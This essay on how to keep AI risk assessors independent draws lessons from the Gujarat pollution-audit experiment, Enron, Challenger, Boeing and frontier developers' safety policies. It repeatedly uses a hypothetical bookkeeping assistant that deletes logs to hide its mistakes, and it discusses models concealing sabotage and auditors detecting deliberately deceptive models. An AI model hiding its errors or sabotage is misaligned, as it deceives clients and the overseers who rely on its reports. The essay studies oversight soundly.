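Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a licence, which the regulator renewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

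Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

In 2009, Duflo and colleagues began a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. At that rate, an auditor who falsified reports on ten plants had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

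In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They ranked auditors by how far their readings differed from the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Auditors' reports under the old system were badly wrong. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of the plants under that system. For particulate air pollution, auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, and the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, and the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal, and the engineers found that 56% were.

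The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Auditors still understated some pollution. They reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

The same audit firms gave different reports depending on who chose, paid and checked them. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new one, so better auditors volunteering for the new system doesn't explain the result. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees more than plants usually paid, but taking and analysing the samples properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the work, so the higher fee doesn't look like a reward for honesty in itself.

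Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was small because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The 0.21 estimate also depends on a few extremely polluted sites under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

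The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution just above the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. The reports changed the plants' behaviour where a penalty was likely to follow, so an honest report on an AI model may change little if nobody has to act on it.

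Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effect could fade if, for example, auditors and the engineers who check them began to collude.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate one change

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses, and no plant under the old system got any of them. The comparison therefore shows only the combined effect of the four changes. To measure the effect of changing the payer alone, the researchers would have needed plants where only the payer changed. The four changes can be combined in 16 ways, which would have left about 30 plants for each combination. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the changes separately.

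The changes also depend on each other. If a central fund paid auditors but plants could still choose them, plants would look for lenient ones. If engineers checked the reports but plants did the hiring, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and continue inventing readings. Each change might therefore have little effect by itself, even if the package would not work without it.

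There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old one. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not assigned them at random, and the estimate relies on assumptions about how reported pollution would otherwise have changed. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system soon after engineers had checked one of their reports.

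Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since auditors know whether they have taken a sample. The experiment is therefore better evidence about fraud and careless work than about honest people who read ambiguous evidence in their employer's favour. In Moore's experiments, agents paid a flat fee still favoured their client in private. Random assignment and central payment would remove an assessor's reason to please a developer, but an assessor who has worked closely with the developer's staff might still favour them.

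Engineers can also measure pollution again to find out who was right. An AI developer's test can be only partly checked this way. A second team can rerun the bookkeeping scenario on the same version of the model and count the deleted log entries, but it has no instrument that shows whether the model meant to hide its mistakes. As a partial solution, Rahman (2012), a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the assessors' bonus could depend on whether they spot a model deliberately trained to conceal its errors. Spotting planted cases would not prove that they can recognise accidental misalignment, which may look different.

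### Independent audits with graded assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its decisions about safety and the models it uses only internally. The plan explicitly covers systems that cause harm by pursuing the wrong goal. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the model or a key assumption changes.

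Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence it deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want it to become the minimum. The next level requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company, and they recommend it as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

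The scale stops a developer from presenting a brief look at one model as a full investigation, but it mainly addresses concealment. An auditor with every transcript can still interpret them in the client's favour, as the forensic experts did with complete case files. Besides the assurance level, which shows how much the auditor saw, readers would need to know who chose the auditor and who could dismiss it.

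Brundage and colleagues propose rules to keep auditors independent of developers. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Experiments give little support to disclosure on its own, and studies of former audit partners leave the value of a waiting period uncertain. Standard contracts are the closest of these to the Gujarat reform, but the strongest version would have someone other than the developer choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say only that alternatives to having the developer pay need urgent study.

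They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Of their recommendations about independence, this one has the best support from accounting, because inspection is the part of Sarbanes-Oxley with the clearest benefits. The PCAOB's recent troubles are a warning for anyone setting up such a body, because the board's separate source of income did not prevent a vote to abolish it or stop the SEC from cutting its budget. An equivalent board for AI would have to criticise audits of some of the richest companies in the country.

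Some of the plan's many co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which test developers' models and could gain from a larger market for audits. Their arguments still deserve consideration, but this conflict of interest is a reason to look for evidence from other industries too.

### Licensed private verifiers

A second proposal would have the government license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers meet safety standards. Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than the companies do, and that competing private firms could keep their methods up to date. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require the largest developers to undergo such an assessment every six months.

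AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the leading versions of this plan, developers would typically select and pay their own verifier. Competition could then reward leniency. Gujarat's old system is a warning because it had nearly the same design. The state licensed private auditors, threatened to withdraw their licences, and even limited how long they could keep a client, which Congress had declined to do in the United States. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and the reports were wrong on a large scale.

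The comparison is limited because Gujarat's regulator gave most reports only a formal review, while a US agency might supervise verifiers more closely. AI verifiers would also have a few famous clients, so a serious mistake could ruin their reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may do more to keep reports reliable in a concentrated market, but add that without oversight, reports have been unreliable even in very concentrated US markets. Andersen failed as Enron's auditor even though it had as much reputation to lose as almost any firm in its profession.

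A common fund would answer much of the objection. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want to separate who pays from who evaluates, and they consider how to collect money and distribute it to verifiers. They note that outsiders now examine a frontier model only when the developer gives them access or hires them, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases. A levy on every large developer, like the one that finances the PCAOB, could pay for assessments by verifiers the developers had not chosen.

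Choosing verifiers at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. For similar reasons, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complicated fields such as financial auditing. A developer might therefore get the same verifier for two or three years, with no power to dismiss it, while a different organisation repeated a sample of the verifier's tests.

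Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to one version of a system and one use. A verifier's approval of the bookkeeping assistant would not carry over to the next version or to a different job. This makes each finding more precise but requires more assessments, which the small number of verifiers may not be able to complete.

### Insurers with money at risk

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay when something goes wrong, whereas a verifier has usually collected its fee by then. Before selling a policy, the insurer would want to examine the developer or send its own experts. Those experts would be working for a company that loses money if they are too optimistic.

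Unlike a bonus for accurate readings, this arrangement doesn't need a second expert to say what the right answer was, because the insurer's claims eventually show whether it charged too little. It could work well for harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as an assistant destroying clients' records. Insurers could compare claims across developers and charge the careless ones more.

Relying on an insurer works much less well for a catastrophe, because the insurer loses no more than the policy covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm and the policy covers $1 billion. The public's expected loss is $1 billion, but the insurer's is only $10 million. If the insurer interprets an ambiguous finding too favorably and halves its estimate of the risk, it undercharges by $5 million and underestimates the public's expected loss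 by $500 million.

Insurers would also struggle to set a price. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers do not agree on how best to model AI risks. Methods from nuclear power and aviation assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose model. An insurer might therefore charge so much that it effectively blocks the model, or exclude misalignment from the policy. A law that simply required insurance could leave the most important risk uncovered.

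The developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premium. A lenient insurer pays for its mistakes only later, and in the meantime its sales staff earn money from new policies. Credit rating agencies have had a similar internal problem. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team did. To guard against this, an insurer would keep the people who assess a model separate from those who sell the policy.

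Insurance and audits can work together. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit AI coverage from developers that sell to the state. An insurer could then rely partly on an audit, provided that the developer had not chosen the auditor. Gujarat's regulator had learned to ignore reports from auditors chosen by the companies they audited, and an insurer that relied on such a report would be risking its money.

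### Assessors who own shares

All three proposals need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people own shares in the companies that build them. Someone who leaves such a company to become an auditor can keep the shares. In financial auditing, SEC regulations bar everyone on an audit team from owning shares in the client. An equivalent rule for AI would exclude a large part of a small profession, at least until those people sold their shares.

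Selling shares may take time. Employees faced limits on selling when Anthropic listed, so a researcher who left then to join an audit firm would have kept most of the stake. Shares in a rival would also bias an assessor, though it is hard to predict which way. A finding of misalignment might help the rival win customers or frighten investors away from every AI company.

Choosing assessors at random does not remove this conflict. If half of all qualified people owned shares in AI companies, a random panel of three would include at least one shareholder seven times out of eight. Paying assessors from a central fund would not help either, because shares worth millions can outweigh the fee. The body that assigns assessors would have to check their holdings first, and either exclude shareholders or require them to sell.

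Banning shareholders completely could leave the panel with people who know too little to challenge the developer. One compromise is to let shareholders explain how a system works and suggest what to test, while people without shares decide what the results mean. Shareholders could still influence the outcome through their explanations, so the panel would need at least one member with enough technical knowledge to question them.

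## Cases where specialists warned and managers decided

Even a developer that uses outside assessors will make many judgments about a model before anyone else sees the evidence. As a safeguard, companies commonly have specialists look for problems while someone else, usually a manager, makes the decision. Auditing, spaceflight, aircraft certification and banking all use some version of this arrangement, and public inquiries have documented how it failed in several of these fields.

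### Andersen's specialists and the Enron team

Arthur Andersen's Professional Standards Group advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. One of its members, Carl Bass, was objecting to Enron's accounting as early as 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. That May another member, Ben Neuhausen, wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, about Andrew Fastow's proposal to trade with Enron, his own employer. "Conflicts galore," Neuhausen wrote. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published Duncan's reply, in which he agreed that the whole thing was a bad idea. But rather than reject the proposal, Duncan asked for Enron's chief executive and board to approve it, and they did.

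The most serious dispute, in early 2001, concerned the Raptors, deals that Andersen had helped design. Two of the four were doing badly, and Enron wanted to combine them with the two successful ones, which would avoid a $300 million loss in the first quarter. Bass and a colleague, John Stewart, concluded that the accounting rules required Enron to report the Raptors separately. Neuhausen testified at Andersen's 2002 trial that Duncan's team disregarded this advice, according to Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*. Bass testified that the team then approved another method, which he also opposed.

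Duncan could do this because the specialists only advised him. As lead partner, he was ultimately responsible for deciding whether Enron's accounts deserved a clean opinion, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2008). Andersen had a second check in Michael Odom, a regional Practice Director with authority to oversee how auditors resolved difficult issues. Odom knew that the firm rated Enron a "maximum risk" client. He reviewed the Raptors before Enron entered into them and sided with the audit team. The SEC found that he had repeatedly acted unreasonably and barred him from practising before it, though he could apply for reinstatement after two years (*In the Matter of Michael Odom, CPA*, 2008). Odom settled without admitting or denying the findings.

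A reader's letter in the Journal of Accountancy claimed that Andersen was the only national accounting firm that let local offices override head office on such questions. The writer relied on press reports, so the letter is weak evidence about other firms, but the trial testimony supports its description of Andersen.

Enron was the Houston office's largest client, and it influenced who advised its auditors. In 1999 Bass lost his auditing duties at an Enron subsidiary because, he said, the company found him "too rule-oriented". In March 2001 Enron complained that he was too "cynical" about its transactions, and the Professional Standards Group itself took him off Enron matters. Duncan told Bass that he had appealed to Enron on his behalf, but Enron's chief accounting officer refused to relent. Enron's directors told the Senate investigators that they had known nothing about this.

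That autumn, Andersen went back over the Raptors, decided that Bass had been right and told Enron to restate its accounts.

Duncan seems to have been aware of the problems. In notes for a 1999 meeting with Enron's audit committee, he wrote that many of the company's practices "push limits", and a colleague later confirmed through a lawyer that the committee had heard this. Duncan also suggested that Enron tell investors more about its prepays, which were in substance loans but which Enron reported as trading. When Enron's managers refused, he signed the audit opinion anyway and, according to the SEC, never told the audit committee about the disagreement. His case is therefore better evidence of a manager giving way to a client than of motivated reasoning.

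Bass was right about the Raptors, but the Texas accountancy board later took away his licence over his own audit work for Enron. That decision was still in dispute almost ten years after the company's collapse, according to AP's *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They recommended in writing against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, and the forecast was far colder.

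In a teleconference before the Challenger launch, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, disputed the evidence that cold made the seals leak. Gas had leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link. Thiokol's team then asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, its senior managers reversed the recommendation against launching without seeking their engineers' agreement, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. One of them, the head of engineering, had been told to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management one". Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

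A contractor normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the engineers had instead been expected to prove that it was unsafe. There had been too few cold launches for either side to prove its case, so the outcome depended largely on which side had the burden of proof.

The engineers could have made a better case with the data they had. Aerossurance cites the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that showing the condition of the seals on every flight would probably have changed the decision. Heat had damaged the seals on four of the 21 earlier launches at 61°F or above, and on all three colder launches. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage. That figure overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after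 the accident, but the pattern was still a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

NASA was Thiokol's customer, and its own managers had a schedule to keep. NASA had formal separation, with safety staff and several levels of review before each launch, but nobody invited the safety staff to the teleconference, and Marshall's managers did not pass the dispute up to the officials who made the final decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that these officials did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would almost certainly have delayed the launch if they had known all the facts.

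### Years of accepted damage

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the decision to what she calls the normalisation of deviance, rather than to managers knowingly gambling with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. When engineers first found damage to an O-ring in 1981, they studied it and concluded that the joint still had a safety margin. Later damage looked similar or only slightly worse, so they accepted that too, each time through the official reviews. By 1986 some damage had become normal. When the engineers warned about the cold, they had no firm numbers to support their fears, and the managers dismissed the warning using standards of evidence that the engineers themselves had long accepted.

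The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's history of the joint supports part of this account. NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. But the commission also found that as the problems became more frequent and severe, NASA played them down in briefings and reports, which is harder to explain as honest habit.

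An accident would have been a disaster for the managers' careers and for the whole shuttle programme, so they had strong reasons not to launch if they thought one likely. Vaughan's explanation is consistent with this, unlike a cynical calculation. Her explanation works less well for the private discussion at Thiokol, where managers changed their minds soon after their customer objected and without any new data. The two accounts are compatible, and Vaughan thinks that commercial and schedule pressure had shaped what people considered normal. Managers may have thought the warning weak because they had already accepted the damage, and then been unwilling to delay the launch over a weak warning because of their customer's reaction.

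If Vaughan is right, an AI developer could remove every financial incentive from its judges and still have this problem. Suppose one version of the bookkeeping assistant deletes its log in 2 of 50 runs, and the company releases it without any trouble. The next version deletes it in 4 runs, and the one after that in 6. Each looks much like the version before it. A fixed limit set before the first release would show the drift more clearly than comparing each version with the previous one.

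### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven people. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its left wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to see it mainly as a repair problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers refused the request.

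The board that investigated the accident proposed moving certain decisions from the shuttle programme to an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as quoted by Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal. The authority alone would grant exceptions to technical standards. According to Spaceflight Now, it would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. Giving it the power to define anomalies addresses the drift that Vaughan described, because the people under pressure to fly would no longer define what was normal.

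The Columbia Accident Investigation Board required a detailed plan for an independent technical engineering authority before shuttles flew again. According to NASA's account of the accident, NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle programme's schedule or costs.

NASA adopted the idea in a weaker form. Its 2004 implementation plan describes a new Engineering and Safety Center, which gave NASA independent testing and analysis. NASA also set up a technical authority under its chief engineer. In 2006 it replaced this with a system of engineering, safety and medical officials who are funded separately from the programmes they oversee. They can take disagreements to higher management, but NASA's administrator makes the final decision.

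In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. Discovery flew in July and came back safely.

The shuttle's safe return does not prove Griffin right, since it was likely even if the chance of disaster was one in 20. But his decision process was much better than the one for Challenger. He had heard the specialists' objections, they had put them in writing, and he gave a reason that other people could examine.

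### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers certify much of their own work. At Boeing, a unit of more than 1,000 people carries out inspections and approves designs on the FAA's behalf, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* (2024). Its members can make decisions that go against Boeing's interests, which gives them more formal power than Andersen's specialists or Thiokol's engineers had, but Boeing pays them and makes decisions about their careers.

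In a 2016 internal survey that a congressional committee later disclosed, 39% of the certifying employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and about 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond.

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a review by outside experts. Their 2024 report, published by the FAA, drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Employees, including some who certified aircraft, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The Seattle Times reported that some told the panel they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns. Others said managers treated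 them differently and sometimes reassigned them, according to CNN's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024). Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

Boeing had by then changed who managed the unit. According to The Air Current, the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference but not removed them, particularly in setting salaries and ranking employees for furlough (temporary layoff). The panel also found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled certifying employees' findings. Some of those decisions may have been correct, but they show that the unit's findings were less final than its formal powers suggest.

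In the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone.

Interviews are a poor way to measure retaliation, because employees can't be sure why they didn't get a raise. But fear of retaliation matters for a safety system even when it is mistaken. An employee who expects to lose a raise over a bad finding may never record the finding, which leaves managers with no warning to overrule.

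### Separating stock analysts from investment bankers

The best statistical evidence on separation inside a firm comes from Wall Street. Analysts at large brokerage firms publish ratings advising investors to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. Investment bankers at the same firms earn fees by helping companies sell shares or merge. A company that dislikes its rating can take that business elsewhere, so the bankers have a reason to want favourable ratings.

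In April 2003, ten of the largest investment banks settled with US regulators over this conflict of interest. The settlement gave analysts a separate reporting line and budget, and barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay or choosing which companies they covered. Analysts could no longer help bankers pitch for business. Each firm still employed both groups, as an AI developer would still employ its alignment researchers and its sales staff.

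Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared ratings before and after the settlement and related rules. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, meaning share prices reacted to them more. Neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common but less informative, and ratings became less informative overall. Analysts whose firms had banking ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it optimistically, but they were still reluctant to rate it pessimistically.

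Some of this may have little to do with the conflict of interest. Many firms switched from five rating categories to three around the same time, and a scale with fewer categories conveys less detail. Share prices had also fallen sharply between 2000 and 2002, which might have made analysts more cautious without any new rules. In an earlier version of the study, Wang and Kadan concluded that the rules had "partially achieved their goal". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) also reviewed the research and found that the studies generally linked the reforms to better recommendations.

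It is less clear how much harm the old ratings did. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that conflicts made ratings more optimistic, but that share prices reacted as if investors had allowed for this. Ordinary investors may have been less able to do so. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study, twenty years after the settlement, which found that recommendations had improved for institutions such as pension funds but not for individual investors. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2017) notes that regulators have relaxed some of the settlement's provisions.

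The most useful finding for an AI developer is that some reluctance to issue bad ratings remained. Separating the alignment team from the product team might stop the alignment team from overpraising a model but still leave it unwilling to write "this model is misaligned". Executives who see only mild reports should ask when the team last gave a model its worst rating. Outsiders also have less evidence than investors did, because a developer makes only a few important rulings a year, far too few to estimate how much to discount them.

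### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating how many borrowers will fail to repay. An overly optimistic model can make a loan look safer than it is, so banks have people other than the model's developers check it. In 2011 US supervisors issued guidance that called for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed.

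The guidance made this depend on incentives, competence and influence. Critics should be separate from the people who built the model, and their pay should reward them for finding faults. They need the technical skill to understand the model, and enough authority and support from senior managers for their findings to have consequences. Andersen's specialists were competent but had too little influence. The Boeing employees who did certification work had formal authority, but their incentives to use it against their employer were weak.

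In April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lets banks adapt their checks to each model's risk and sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. The agencies call such models "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A bank that used the bookkeeping assistant would therefore have to decide for itself how far to apply these principles.

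The supervisors base their guidance on experience and industry comments, which is weaker support than the before-and-after comparison of analysts' ratings. The three conditions are still a useful checklist, because a company can meet one of them and believe it has solved the whole problem.

### Four features of internal separation

The cases differ in whom the specialists reported to, whether they could stop a decision, who controlled their pay and assignments, and what happened to their objections.

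| Case | Reporting line | Power to stop the decision | Pay and assignments | Record of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen | A unit outside the client team | None | The firm, which gave in to the client's complaint | Emails that Enron's board never saw |
| Challenger | Thiokol's managers | None | Thiokol, which depended on NASA for business | A written warning that never reached the final decision-makers |
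| NASA in 2006 | Officials outside the shuttle programme | Could object, but the administrator decided | Separate from the programme's budget | Written objections that the administrator had seen |
| Boeing | Boeing, on the FAA's behalf | Yes, but Boeing and the FAA sometimes overruled them | Boeing | Reporting systems that staff distrusted |
| Analysts after 2003 | Research managers outside banking | Issued their own ratings | Bankers excluded | Published ratings |

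These cases show that some features are not enough alone. Bass reported outside Duncan's team, but that did not protect him once the client complained. Boeing's employees could withhold approval but feared for their pay. The cases cannot show how much each feature matters, because they differ in many other ways too.

Senior officials would probably have stopped the Challenger launch if the dissent had reached them, assuming the commission was right about how they would have responded. At Andersen, however, 14 senior partners heard the worries about Enron and still kept the client. A record of dissent helps most when the person who receives it has less to lose from a delay than the person who made the original decision.

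Giving specialists a veto would prevent managers from overruling them, but specialists who are blamed for a bad release and not penalized for a needless delay will be too cautious. A milder rule would let an executive overrule a finding of misalignment only by signing a written explanation, which would go to the board with the finding. The executive could still release the bookkeeping assistant, but could not later claim that nobody had objected.

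### Warnings that turn out to be groundless

Disasters are a biased sample of decisions to overrule specialists. After an accident, investigators with legal powers search the files and often find someone who predicted it. Nobody holds a similar inquiry when managers overrule a warning and no accident follows, so most groundless warnings never become public. Discovery's 2006 flight is an exception because the disagreement was public before the launch.

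Suppose that a company makes 1,000 decisions and its specialists object to 100 of them. Managers overrule 80 of these objections, and 4 of those 80 decisions end in disaster, as do 2 of the 900 decisions that nobody opposed. Anyone who reads the six inquiry reports will learn that managers overruled specialists in four of the six cases, but not that they did so 76 other times without a disaster.

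In this invented company, the specialists' warnings are valuable even though 95% of the overruled ones proved groundless, because the chance of disaster is 5% when managers overrule an objection and about 0.2% when nobody objects. Whether the managers were wrong to overrule them depends on how bad a disaster is compared with a delay. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold for delaying is a 1% chance of disaster, as in the earlier example, and the managers should have delayed in all 80 cases if they could not tell which warnings were more serious. If it is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%, and overruling the specialists was reasonable.

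The study of stock analysts avoids this bias because it covers ratings in general, not just those that ended in scandal. An AI developer could do something similar by recording every objection, the ruling on it and what happened afterwards, including objections that later seem unfounded. The record would still be incomplete, because a misaligned model can behave well for a long time after release, so an objection that seems groundless after a year may still prove correct.

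## Who finds and who decides under the companies' written rules

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published rules for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Under all of them, specialists examine the model and people higher up decide, much as at Andersen and Thiokol. The rules differ in who hears the specialists' objections, who can reverse the decision, and whether they take into account what the deciders stand to gain.

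These rules cover only extreme harm. They would not cover a bookkeeping assistant merely because it hid its mistakes from a client. That behavior would matter as a sign that the same model might also hide sabotage when working inside the company that built it. The company also judges whether the behavior is such a sign.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Among the dangers it covers is misalignment in "high-stakes settings", where a model could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The procedure has four steps:

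1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models.
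4. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management.

This would have prevented one of the failures before the Challenger launch, when the officials who made the final decision never heard that engineers opposed launching. At Anthropic, the internal criticism goes to the two people who decide, but it normally reaches the board and the trust, which could hold them to account, only after the decision. Nothing in the procedure requires the two deciders to answer the criticism in writing.

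Co-founders with large stakes in the company have held both posts. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, according to AI Productivity. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear and is one of the people who receive complaints that the company has broken it.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis only if it determines that a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks. Otherwise, it can release a new model with a system card and whatever approval the Responsible Scaling Officer considers necessary.

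The rule that two people decide has one exception. Anthropic may reason that its model adds little danger because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, which the policy calls marginal risk analysis. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

The exception makes an easily abused argument harder to use, but it also gives the deciders a reason to prefer a harmless explanation of the evidence. Suppose a model that writes much of Anthropic's code has deleted logs in a test. If the executives blame a confusing instruction, they can call the risk low without mentioning rivals, and the decision stays with them. If they conclude that the model is misaligned but want to keep using it because competitors' models are no better, they need two more bodies to agree. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether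 the comparison with rivals played a major role, but it is probably the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the judgment calls on interpretation.

### The stress-testing team

Anthropic has a stress-testing team whose job includes looking for flaws in the safety reports of colleagues who run the tests and build the safeguards. The team reviews these reports before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk about an earlier version of the policy, the team's leader calls it a "second line of defense" after those colleagues.

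The best-documented example is a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025. The review team had the same information as the report's writers, checked their facts, redid much of the analysis and wrote a critique. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, the team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. The writers did not accept every concern the reviewers raised, but Anthropic published the report and the critique together, saying it did not want to delay until everyone agreed.

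Publishing the critique was a good decision because it left a dated record of the disagreement and let readers judge whether the writers had good answers. The team also saw the passages Anthropic removed from the public versions of later reports, including those on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it could tell whether a missing passage would have weakened the argument.

The team's agreement with the conclusion is weaker evidence. Its members work for the company and, like the forensic experts who scored offenders for one side, knew which answer would be welcome. But they also have an interest in finding misalignment. Much of their research consists of deliberately building models that misbehave, and the leader says in the talk that such models can help make the case for a pause or other drastic action. A team like that may well be harder to reassure than most employees, though it is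 impossible to say whether the two interests balance.

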